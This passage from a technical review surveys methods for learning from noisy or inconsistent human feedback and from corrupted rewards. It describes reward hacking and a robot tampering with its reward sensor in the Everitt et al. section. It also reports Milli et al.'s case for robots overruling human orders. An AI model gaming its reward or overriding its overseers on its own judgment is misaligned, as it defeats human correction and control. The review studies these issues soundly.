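2. If the assumed error rate is 30%, the agent keeps the 70% of labels with the lowest losses.
3. It flips a set share of the labels with the highest losses and discards any that remain.
4. The policy and the classifier both learn from the kept and the flipped labels.

The assumed rate determines how many labels the agent rejects, and the classifier determines which ones. A wrong rate causes mistakes even if the classifier gives every wrong label a higher loss than every correct one. In a batch of 100 labels, if 40 are wrong but the agent assumes 20, it keeps 80 labels, and a quarter of those are wrong. If only 10 are wrong but the agent assumes 30 and flips the 15 with the highest loss, it turns five correct labels into mistakes.

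Li and colleagues also assume that the errors are random flips at a constant rate. A camera that loses sight of the cup in four cells breaks this assumption. If the classifier has no correct labels from those cells, it will probably learn the camera's mistakes, which will then have a low loss. Li and colleagues leave this kind of error to future work.

The researchers tested the method on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Door Key (finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal). The simulated teacher followed a trained policy and labelled an action "right" only if it was the best one. They then flipped some of the labels at random.

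With unlimited feedback, plain Deep COACH eventually learned Cart Pole even when 40% of the labels were wrong. With limited labels, its performance got worse during training. CANDERE-COACH did much better with limited feedback. At 30% errors, it learned all three tasks and beat Deep COACH on each. At 40%, it still scored highest, but it was unstable on Cart Pole and fell short of the return of 200 that counts as success on Lunar Lander. The paper's claim that the method works with up to 40% wrong labels is therefore too strong for Lunar Lander, the hardest task.

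The method relies heavily on a few labels known to be correct, which serve as a small reference signal and which someone must be able to vouch for. In Cart Pole with 30% errors, a classifier trained on 25 of these labels and then left unchanged barely filtered anything. About 70% of the labels it kept were correct, the same share as before filtering. When the classifier kept learning alongside the agent, the share rose to about 95%. When the initial labels themselves contained errors, the full method still worked well at error rates of 10% and 20% but began to degrade at 30%.

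### Praise for near misses

A single error rate also requires a clear line between right and wrong actions. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, replaced this line with a gradual decline. In their model, a teacher is most likely to praise the action they prefer, and the probability of praise falls as the agent's action gets further from it:

$$p^+ = \mu^+ e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad p^- = \mu^-\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right]$$

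Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the teacher says "right" and "wrong", and with the remaining probability the teacher stays silent. The distance from the preferred action is d, μ⁺ and μ⁻ set how often the teacher gives each label, σ sets how tolerant the teacher is, and ε is a small constant that keeps p⁻ above zero.

If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are 0.9, σ is 1 and ε is 0.01, the teacher praises the preferred action 90% of the time. For an action one step away, the teacher says "right" 55% of the time and "wrong" 36% of the time. A method that treats every action except the preferred one as wrong would count 60% of the labels on that neighbouring action as errors, although the teacher is only being tolerant.

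The algorithm estimates the preferred action in each state and the teacher's σ during training, while averaging over possible values of μ⁺ and μ⁻. The researchers tested it with 40 students who adjusted the lighting in a real room for reading, watching videos and talking. The room had ten light levels, and each student continued until satisfied. One comparison method was Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL with its error rate fixed at 0.1. Another, UCB, turned labels into scores and favoured levels it had tried less often.

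| Method | Total squared distance from the preferred level, per situation | Steps per situation |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 40.48 | 14.72 |
| I-SABL | 23.22 | 8.21 |
| Students choose the level themselves | 17.75 | 7.85 |
| He and colleagues | 13.33 | 5.96 |

The new method also beat I-SABL and UCB when 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. In simulations, learning σ worked better than fixing it at a wrong value but not as well as knowing it in advance. The method beat I-SABL and UCB even with simulated teachers who did not follow its formula, as long as the best action still received the most praise and the least criticism.

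The method requires a meaningful distance between actions. One light level can be close to another, but in the cup task "left" is no closer to "down" than to "up". The lighting test also doesn't assess whether the teacher is right, because the goal is the student's satisfaction. The method only has to estimate separately what each person wants.

### Trust scores from a group's verdict

When several teachers comment on the same action, the agent can compare their feedback. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) combines the teachers' labels into a single label, uses it as the reward, and then raises or lowers the agent's trust in each teacher according to whether that teacher agreed with it.

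For each teacher, the agent keeps a count α of evidence in their favour and a count β of evidence against them. If a teacher with no record is assumed to be right half the time, trust is

$$P = \frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+2}$$

The agent calculates the verdict both by a vote in which each teacher's weight is P and by a Bayesian calculation that multiplies the odds, much as Advise does with repeated labels. It relies on the vote at first, when it knows little about the teachers, and gives more weight to the Bayesian result as evidence accumulates.

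The agent then adds an amount i to α for every teacher who agreed with the verdict and to β for every teacher who did not. This amount is the difference between the probabilities that the action is right and that it is wrong. In a first vote of three against two, i is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the majority's trust rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the minority's falls to 0.45. If all five agree, their trust rises to 0.67. Close votes therefore affect trust less than clear ones. (The worked examples in this section are arithmetic from the published formulas.)

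Guo and colleagues tested the combination rule on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 50 simulated teachers, each of whom answered about 10% of the questions. The rule was usually more accurate than simple voting, weighted voting or the Bayesian calculation alone. Simple voting did slightly better only when all the teachers were equally accurate and were right less than 75% of the time, so there were no differences in accuracy to estimate.

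In a 10-by-10 grid world, an agent with five teachers who were right 70% of the time on average learned a policy that reached about 90% of the best solution. An agent with one teacher reached about 70%. The full system also stores old labels and asks the teachers again when the verdict is uncertain. It needed about a tenth as many labels as a version that asked after every action, and it learned a better policy when teacher accuracy was in the middle range.

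All of this assumes that more than half the teachers do better than guessing. The trust score measures how well a teacher agrees with the group's verdict, which comes from the same teachers. Suppose four of five teachers share a mistake about a kind of move, and the fifth is right. After one vote, each of the four has a trust of 0.62 and the fifth has 0.38. If they split the same way on the next move of this kind, the agent's confidence in the mistake rises from 80% to 88%. Each of the four then has a trust of 0.70, and the fifth has 0.30.

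### A trust value that can turn negative

In Guo and colleagues' work, the teachers comment on the same actions. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes TriTrust-PBRL, a preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) method that can compare teachers who have never judged the same behaviour. It learns one reward function from all the teachers' preferences, along with a signed trust value for each teacher.

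Let R(τ) be the learned total reward for a stretch of behaviour τ, and let α_k be the trust in teacher k. (This α has nothing to do with the evidence count in MTIRL.) The probability that teacher k prefers τ_i to τ_j is

$$P_k(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(\tau_i)-R(\tau_j)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose τ_i is worth 2 points more than τ_j. The model predicts that a teacher with a trust of 1 will choose τ_i 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 will choose it 50% of the time, and one with a trust of −1 will choose it 12% of the time. So when a teacher with a trust of −1 chooses τ_j, that is evidence that τ_i is better.

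The agent adjusts the trust values and the reward together by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error. Write ΔR for the difference in reward, and let y be 1 if the teacher chose τ_i and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss for one teacher's trust is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum \big[\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R$$

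The agent moves α_k in the opposite direction to this gradient. If trust is 0 and ΔR is 2, a teacher who chooses τ_i contributes (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, which raises trust. A teacher who chooses τ_j contributes +1, which lowers trust. If the teacher is guessing, these contributions cancel on average. If a guesser's trust is 0.5, the average contribution is (0.73 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.46, which moves trust back towards 0.

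Every term in this gradient contains ΔR, so the agent judges each teacher against a reward it has learned from the same teachers. TriTrust-PBRL has no outside reward to check the teachers against, unlike the eight-teacher Pac-Man experiment, where the game's own rewards could show which teachers had their labels reversed.

### Reversing the reward and every trust value

Suppose the agent has learned that clip A is worth 3 and clip B is worth 1, and that three teachers have a trust of 1 and a fourth has −1. Now reverse everything, so that A is worth −3, B is worth −1, the first three teachers have a trust of −1 and the fourth has 1. For each of the first three, the model used to multiply 1 by 2 and now multiplies −1 by −2. Both products are 2, so the predicted choices are identical, and the same is true for the fourth teacher. In general,

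$$(-\alpha_k)\,[-R(\tau_i)+R(\tau_j)] = \alpha_k\,[R(\tau_i)-R(\tau_j)]$$

Therefore, no number of preferences can show which version is correct. If the agent learns the reversed reward and maximises it, it tries to do the opposite of what the reliable teachers want.

The paper proves that this reversal is the only ambiguity that affects behaviour, provided the teachers' comparisons overlap enough and the agent fixes the scale by setting the largest trust value to 1 or −1. (Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the predictions the same, but it doesn't change behaviour.) The proof does not cover the paper's experiments, because the teachers there judged separate sets of clips. The reward network that they all train connects them.

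TriTrust-PBRL's starting point determines which of the two versions it learns. At first, the reward is 0 for every clip and all teachers are trusted equally, so the first update works like a vote. If three teachers are reliable and one is reversed, the three outweigh the one and move the reward in the right direction. The trust values then adjust to fit that reward, which gives the reliable teachers more influence. This works only if reliable teachers outnumber reversed ones, which the paper calls the *reliable-majority condition*.

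The test used four simulated teachers and a known true reward. Each teacher compared 256 pairs of artificial trajectories. By the formula, even the reliable teachers chose the better trajectory only about 73% of the time. The table shows how often, over 200 runs, the learned reward pointed in the right direction, meaning that its correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

| Teachers | Reward starts at zero | Large random starting reward |
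|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reversed teachers, the method failed because it followed the majority, as designed, and inverted the feedback of the only reliable teacher.

A large random starting reward points in an arbitrary direction before any teacher gives a preference, and the researchers argue that the trust values then adapt to it. That explains why the majority no longer decides the outcome, but a random direction alone would produce a success rate closer to 50% than to 18%. The rate may be lower because every teacher at first seems to be guessing when judged against a random reward, so the agent lowers its trust in all of them. Trust starts at 0.01, and with the published settings the first step would take it to about −0.03, so the agent would begin by inverting every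 teacher's preferences.

An ordinary neural network would probably not have this problem. In every mixture where reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, performance stayed at 92% or better until the starting reward differences were larger than the researchers expect from a typical network. Still, a designer with no true reward to check against could not directly tell that a run had gone wrong.

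The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, guessing and reversed teachers in a group of ten. With starting rewards of zero, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones. It did about as well as chance when the two were equal in number, and learned a reversed reward when reversed teachers outnumbered reliable ones. Guessing teachers had little effect except near a tie, so reliable teachers do not have to make up more than half of the group. With large random starting rewards, the average success rate was only 57%, even when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones.

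A reversed teacher who is less consistent gets a less negative trust value. In simulations, an otherwise reliable teacher who gave the opposite answer on a random 25% of comparisons ended up with a slightly positive trust value, and one who did so on 50% ended up close to zero. When three reliable teachers also gave feedback, the method found the right direction in every run. But if a teacher reversed her answers only in certain situations, those answers would still contain information that a single trust value cannot use. The researchers list trust that depends on the situation as future work.

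### Robot-control tasks

A reward that points in the right direction can still produce a poor policy, so the researchers also trained agents on four simulated control tasks. They built TriTrust-PBRL into PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns a reward from preferences while training a policy on it, so a mistake in the reward can affect which behaviour the agent shows its teachers next.

In three of the tasks, the agent had four simulated teachers, one of which was reversed in the main test. The comparison methods were PEBBLE itself and two methods that look for faulty individual preferences, RIME and MCP. Results are averages over ten runs.

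- In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm gets a reward for success only, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME reached about half that rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed close to zero. An agent trained on the true reward reached 100%.
- In Door-Open, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply.
- In Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal has to run fast, TriTrust-PBRL reached a return of about 800. The best of the other methods, RIME, reached 570.

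The gaps were smaller when the fourth teacher guessed instead of reversing every preference. This fits the theory, because inverting labels only helps if they are wrong more often than right, and random guesses between two options are wrong only about half the time.

The fourth task, Walker-Walk, used five teachers and varied the number of comparisons. With two reliable teachers and three guessers, the return after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one guesser with a reversed teacher raised it to 533. This replacement helped in three of the four pairs of groups that differed only in this way. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, once the agent had enough good preferences without the reversed teacher.

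In this task, the researchers also compared signed trust with a version that estimated the probability that each teacher reports the correct preference, which is closer to Yamagata and colleagues' use of C. This version learned more slowly and levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for the full TriTrust-PBRL method. The full method also reduces the influence of low-trust teachers by more than the basic formula does, and without this extra reduction its return levelled off at about 550.

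The comparison with RIME and MCP was somewhat unequal, as the researchers acknowledge, because those methods are not designed for a teacher who reverses every answer. TriTrust-PBRL also uses information about which teacher gave each preference. All the teachers were simulated, and each one either answered reliably, guessed, or reversed its answers throughout. A real group might include few people who are wrong about everything and more who share the same few errors.

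### The same assumptions in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model on people's choices between two answers. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs in modern datasets may be wrong or inconsistent. Developers usually have no reward function to check those pairs against.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume a known error rate, as CANDERE-COACH does. DPO, or direct preference optimization, adjusts a language model so that it becomes more likely to produce the chosen answer and less likely to produce the rejected one. Let L be the usual DPO loss for a preference as recorded, and L′ the loss for the same pair with the preference reversed. If each preference is wrong with probability ε, robust DPO uses

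$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.4, this is 3L − 2L′. The agent uses three times the correct loss minus twice the reversed loss for a correctly recorded pair, and three times the reversed loss minus twice the correct loss for a wrongly recorded pair. Averaged over 60% correct and 40% wrong records, the reversed loss cancels and only the correct loss remains.

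Random errors then no longer bias the training, but they still make it less precise. The proven bound on the model's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so the amount of data needed grows with the square of that number. At an error rate of ε = 0.1, the model needs about 1.6 times as many preferences as without errors. At ε = 0.4 it needs 25 times as many, and at ε = 0.5 no amount is enough.

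The researchers tested the loss by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true preferences. When they flipped 40% of the preferences, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as training on clean data. A common correction that softens the labels reached 0.83. The theory assumes ε is known, but in practice the researchers choose it by trying several values, which is harder without a reliable way to score the results.

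Cao and colleagues estimate the error rate for each annotator instead. Their method, RE-PO, alternates between two steps, like the EM methods for reinforcement learning. It first calculates the probability w that a recorded preference is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here η is the annotator's estimated reliability, and p is the probability the language model itself gives the recorded preference. The method then updates the model using w as a weight and sets η to the average of w over that annotator's labels.

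Suppose η is 0.8. An untrained model has a p of 0.5, so w is also 0.8. If the model later gives the recorded preference only a 10% chance, w falls to 0.31, and training now favours the opposite preference. The model's own estimates serve as the reference signal, just as the agent's policy did for Yamagata and colleagues. The researchers prove that the method can recover the annotators' true reliability if the model's preferences already match the true ones, but producing that match is the purpose of the training. Starting every η at 0.5 or higher also assumes that annotators are right more often than not.

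RE-PO generally improved four training methods on two language models, by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers win comparisons. These gains are evidence that the weighting helps on realistic data, but they don't show that the estimated reliabilities were correct.

The most recent of these methods uses agreement more directly. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) present RGPO, which starts with several people's judgements on each pair of answers. It estimates how often each annotator chooses the first answer, the second or a tie, depending on which of the three is the true preference. From these estimates, it infers the true preference for each pair and calculates a reliability score for each annotator.

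RGPO also gives disputed pairs less weight. If five equally reliable annotators all agree, the agreement score is 1, and if they split three to two, it is 0.03. The final weights depend on a setting the designer chooses. At 0.5, the unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.98 and the disputed pair gets 0.53. The weight never falls below one half, so a pair that divides annotators evenly still influences the model. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO outperforms standard methods on language-model benchmarks.

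### When teachers share a mistake

Methods that rely on agreement usually treat errors as independent. If three teachers are each correct 80% of the time and all give the same label, MTIRL's Bayesian calculation gives odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, that the label is correct. If they all rely on the same misleading view of the table, their three labels provide no more evidence than one, and the odds should be 4 to 1. The agent then estimates a 1.5% chance of error when the real chance is 20%.

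Teachers can easily share a misunderstanding because they often get the same instructions, see the same screen and come from the same recruitment pool. Suppose three of five teachers believe the cup is in the top left cell and two know that it is in the top right. All five agree on whether to move up or down, but the three mistaken teachers always outvote the other two on whether to move left or right. The majority label therefore always matches the labels of the mistaken three, so the agent gives them the highest possible trust and learns to reach for the top left cell.

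More teachers of the same kind would make the agent more confident without making it more accurate. The agent needs evidence from outside the group, such as a few checked labels. TriTrust-PBRL suggests using an external source to settle the direction of the reward. This takes very little data when the only choice is between a reward and its exact reverse. If a trusted source is right 90% of the time, the majority of five of its preferences is right 99% of the time.

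A partial mistake is harder to correct. In the cup example, checked labels on moves up and down would support all five teachers equally. The designer would have to include some moves to the left and right, without knowing in advance that the teachers are wrong about these. An agent with a reward function would eventually detect the mistake by failing to grasp the cup, provided the reward is not corrupted.

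### When teachers want different things

A teacher can also disagree with the majority without being wrong. In the lighting study, the students were training the system for their own use, so they didn't need to agree. But suppose four people share a room, and three prefer bright light while the fourth prefers dim light. If each consistently chooses the setting closer to their preference, their answers look exactly like those of three reliable teachers and one reversed teacher.

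TriTrust-PBRL would then give the fourth person a negative trust value, so the agent would count each of her requests for dim light as a vote for bright light. This would be more unfair than ignoring her. A method that estimates annotator reliability can have the same effect if it treats a person's consistent disagreement with the group as consistent error.

This follows from the assumption that all the teachers are describing one reward. RE-PO also assumes a single true preference behind each pair of answers. Huang and colleagues recognise that annotators may disagree because of cultural background, personal taste or an ambiguous question. They describe their inferred preference as a statistical summary, not necessarily the objectively correct answer. However, RGPO still uses that summary to score each annotator's reliability, so someone whose values differ from the majority's can get the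 same low score as someone careless.

Lowering the weight of disputed pairs does not solve this either, because the model learns less from questions on which people disagree but still has the majority's answer as its target. This may be a sensible precaution for questions of fact, but for questions of taste or values, a designer may need to know about the disagreement.

A consistency check like LUNAA's can help separate some of these cases, because a careless teacher will contradict herself more often than one with different values. If many people judge the same pairs, the designer can also look for groups who disagree with the majority in the same way. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* notes that an earlier method, Crowd-PrefRL, can identify minority viewpoints when every user answers every question. This is harder when each teacher answers a separate set of questions, as in TriTrust-PBRL's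 experiments.

But people who share a misunderstanding would also repeat their answers and agree with each other. A designer could distinguish them from people with different values by showing people the consequences of their feedback. Someone who thought the cup was on the left should change her mind when she sees the gripper close on an empty table. If she instead prefers dim light, she will still want it after seeing the room lit both ways.

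## When the reward function is wrong and the teacher is right

Methods that check a teacher against rewards treat the reward function as correct, but designers make mistakes too. Suppose the gripper starts two cells to the left of the cup, and a glass of water stands in the cell between them. The designer forgot about the glass, so the agent still gets +100 for a successful grasp and −1 for each move. Moving straight across knocks the glass over and gives a return of 98. Going around the glass takes two extra moves and gives 96. The teacher can see the glass, so she labels the first move of the direct route "wrong".

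### How an objection becomes encouragement

Under REPaIR, a "wrong" label on an action from the best episode so far gets a trust of 0, so the agent inverts it and records the teacher's objection as approval of the move that spills the water. If the worst return the agent has stored is −25, trust in her "right" label on the detour is 121/123, or 0.98, so the agent keeps that label. The agent now has approval for both routes, and the route with the spill earns two more points of reward.

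If a control-sharing agent follows the labels 80% of the time and has already learned to prefer the direct route, it would hit the glass on about 20% of its attempts with the teacher's original labels. After REPaIR inverts the objection, the two moves tie for the best label. If the agent breaks ties at random, it would hit the glass on about 60% of its attempts.

These figures follow from the published rule rather than from experiments, because Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR only with rewards they assumed to be correct.

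By the same kind of derivation, an agent with a single Ĉ for the whole teacher copes better with an isolated mistake in the reward. If the teacher's Ĉ is 0.9 from her labels elsewhere, the agent uses that value at the glass too. With Yamagata and colleagues' temperature of 1.5, each "wrong" label lowers the direct move's score by about 3.3 points. The direct move's Q-value is about 17 points higher than the detour's (with γ = 0.9), so the detour scores higher after six such labels. But if the reward favours the wrong action in states that account for 60% of the weight in the average, Ĉ for a perfect teacher settles near 0.4. The agent then inverts all her labels, even where she and the reward agree.

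LUNAA never inverts advice. Early in training, it would probably accept the teacher's advice to go round the glass, since the detour's return is almost as high as the best one. Once its self-confidence had risen to 1, it would ignore her and take the direct route.

If the glass were empty and unbreakable, the teacher's objection would be a mistake and REPaIR would be right to reject it. The agent would receive the same labels and the same returns whether or not the objection was a mistake.

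### What an agent cannot learn from a corrupt reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, showed how serious this ambiguity is. Their *corrupt reward MDP*, which inspired the Imperfect Feedback MDP, applies a corruption function to the reward in each state s:

$$\hat R(s) = \Gamma_s(\dot R(s))$$

The agent sees only the observed reward $\hat R$, but its designers want it to maximise the true reward $\dot R$. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

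Suppose the robot's sensor shows 1 for showering and 0.3 for baking a cake. The sensor may be right, or it may show 1 minus the true value, in which case showering is worth 0 and baking 0.7. A robot that always showers loses nothing if the sensor is right and 0.7 per step if it is reversed. For a robot that always bakes, these losses are swapped. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.35 per step either way, and experience won't help it do better, because both possibilities produce the same readings.

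Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure *regret*, how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knows the true reward function. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse, which creates an ambiguity similar to the one in TriTrust-PBRL.

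A designer can avoid this result by ruling out some kinds of corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, for example because the robot is back in the lab, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. These assumptions are still not enough for an agent that learns only from its own rewards. Even if it can reach every state, stay wherever it likes and find plenty of high rewards, its regret can be close to the maximum. With ten risky states, it can lose 0.9 per step in the long run, out of a possible 1.

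This applies even to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The agent eventually settles on the state that seems best, and it cannot tell from anything it observes there that the state is corrupt.

### Observing a state from somewhere else

The agent is stuck because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

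Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most one state is corrupt, observations from three different states are enough, because at least two of them are correct. The agent can then reduce its average regret to zero over time. They expect this to work when an agent learns from stories or from careful human evaluations given in the lab. Watching a person act may not be enough, since the person's actions mostly reveal the value of states near the current one.

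The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but not for a reward function whose designer forgot about the glass. That reward function would be wrong about the glass in the same way wherever the agent was, so a majority vote would not correct the error. To detect it, the agent needs a source that doesn't share the error, such as a teacher who can see the table. REPaIR has such a teacher, but changes her objection to match the reward before using it.

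Everitt and colleagues note that errors in human judgement probably require different assumptions, and they don't claim that a fallible teacher solves the problem. They present no experiment to test their theorem about decoupled feedback.

Their experiments test *quantilisation*, which requires no extra information. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random among all states above a threshold δ. If corrupt states are rare among those with high rewards, it will probably pick a good one. The researchers used a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each:

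| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax exploration | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and observed an average reward of about 0.92. The quantilisers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent can still settle on the corrupt tile by chance. Quantilisers also have to visit every state first, which is impractical in a large task.

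### When a robot should overrule a person

An agent whose reward function may be wrong can do whatever the teacher says. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examined the downsides of this when the teacher makes mistakes. In their model, a person knows the true reward and gives the robot an order at each step. The robot doesn't know the reward, but it can use the orders so far to infer what the person wants and decide whether to obey the latest one.

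If a person orders the better of two actions 80% of the time, a robot that always obeys is right 80% of the time. If the person's mistakes are random, a robot that has seen hundreds of orders can infer what the person wants and be right almost always. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

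In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each with ten *features*, the properties of an action that the person might care about. It acted on the preferences that made the person's past orders most likely. Over time it earned more reward than an obedient robot and disobeyed more often, until it followed only optimal orders. With a more error-prone person, it took longer to learn but eventually gained more by disobeying.

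All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person, and some errors in that model do more harm than others. Misjudging how often the person makes random mistakes did not change the simulated robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated preferences. The same error can change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot, which also relies on its initial beliefs. A robot given irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. When the robot lacked features that the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

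The glass is a missing feature of this kind. Suppose the robot's model includes only progress towards the cup. Most of the person's orders move the gripper closer to the cup, so the robot infers that she wants it. When she orders the gripper to move down, away from the cup, the robot can explain the order only as a mistake. It will therefore overrule the one order that contains information about the glass. If its model also included distance to the glass, the robot could explain all her orders without assuming any mistakes.

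An agent with a fixed reward function is worse off than this robot, because its reward can lack the same feature and it never revises that reward in response to what the teacher says.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until their models are better. Their evidence comes from mathematical analysis and simulations in which the person makes only random mistakes, so it does not show that obedience is safer with a teacher who consistently misunderstands the task.

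### Using disagreement to question the reward

A robot with the right features should nearly always be able to explain a single order, and Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to take the ordered action. If too many orders fail this check, the robot concludes that its model is missing features and continues to obey. In simulations, this robot did better than the original robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

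An agent that has a reward function could look for a similar pattern, such as a teacher who objects to the same move every time. Random mistakes rarely produce this pattern, but it also appears when an arm blocks the teacher's view of the cup, so the agent cannot use it to determine whether the reward or the teacher is wrong.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains* (Sridharan, 2011) compared the teacher's feedback with several reward-based policies because the reward might be wrong. If some of these policies went round the glass, they would support the teacher's objection. But if all of them had learned from the same faulty reward, they would probably go straight through the glass, and their agreement would count against the teacher.

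Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, take the teacher's side. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction g to the designer's reward:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The agent first learns a policy from the designer's reward. The teacher then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older controller or a simple rule. The agent updates g to fit her preferences, learns a new policy from the corrected reward, and repeats the process.

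Many corrections could fit the same preference, so PBRR favours small, targeted ones. Where the teacher agrees with the original reward, it keeps the correction g close to zero. Where she disagrees, it is designed to lower the reward for the behaviour she rejects and leave the reward for the behaviour she prefers unchanged. This suits reward functions that give too much reward to a harmful shortcut. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this error the usual cause of *reward hacking*, where an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

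In the glass example, the original reward gives 98 to the direct route and 96 to the detour. Under the preference model that PBRR uses, a teacher who shared that reward would choose the detour only 12% of the time. Lowering the direct route to 94 raises this to 88%. PBRR therefore makes the harmful route less attractive in response to the same objection that REPaIR turns into approval. (This is arithmetic from the formula, ignoring discounting.)

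On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, PBRR consistently outperformed methods that learned a reward from preferences alone or corrected the designer's reward in other ways, and it needed substantially fewer preferences. But the teachers were simulated and chose according to the true reward, with some random errors. If a real teacher consistently objected to a harmless route, PBRR would treat her mistake as a fault in the reward and change a reward that was already correct. REPaIR and PBRR each assume that one source is basically right, and neither uses disagreement between the teacher and the reward to find out which is right.

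### Asking the teacher about the disagreement

A robot that learns its reward from people could also ask them targeted questions, and two papers from 2026 develop ways to do this. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu start with a person demonstrating a task, such as carrying a coffee cup past a laptop. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration, the person probably cares about that. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to control the distance.

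The robot compares how much each feature varies with how much it would expect that feature to vary if the person were paying attention to it and if they were not. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. These targeted requests helped the robot recover the person's reward significantly better than random requests or simply collecting more demonstrations. The tests included simulations and a user study with a real robot arm.

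*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, presents a method that requires less work from the person. The robot shows her two ways of doing the task that differ in the feature it is unsure about, tells her what to focus on, and asks which she prefers. To choose its questions, it keeps what it learned about the features she demonstrated well and discards its unreliable estimates for the others. In simulations, this improved on a standard method for choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the question-selection method and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further.

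Neither method starts with a designer's faulty reward or with a teacher who objects to what the reward recommends, so applying them to such a conflict is an extrapolation. In the glass example, the robot could show both routes and ask the teacher to focus on the glass. If she still preferred the detour, that would be evidence of a missing feature. If she said she had lost sight of the cup, the robot could disregard her earlier label.

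However, the glass must already be on the robot's list of possible features. Both papers assume that a person or a language model has provided a suitable list. Merker and colleagues cite other work in which a robot flags human input that fits none of its possible explanations. That may be more useful when the relevant feature is missing from the list, although the robot would still have to find out what that feature was.

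### When an automated evaluator supplies the reward

Agents that operate a computer through its screen often have no built-in reward, because most programs do not report whether a task is finished. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* uses a vision-language model to provide the reward. The model receives the instruction and the final screenshot, and outputs 1 if the task looks complete and 0 if not.

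Let f⁺ be the probability that it accepts a failed attempt, and f⁻ the probability that it rejects a successful one. The method replaces the evaluator's verdict $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f^+}{1 - f^+ - f^-}$$

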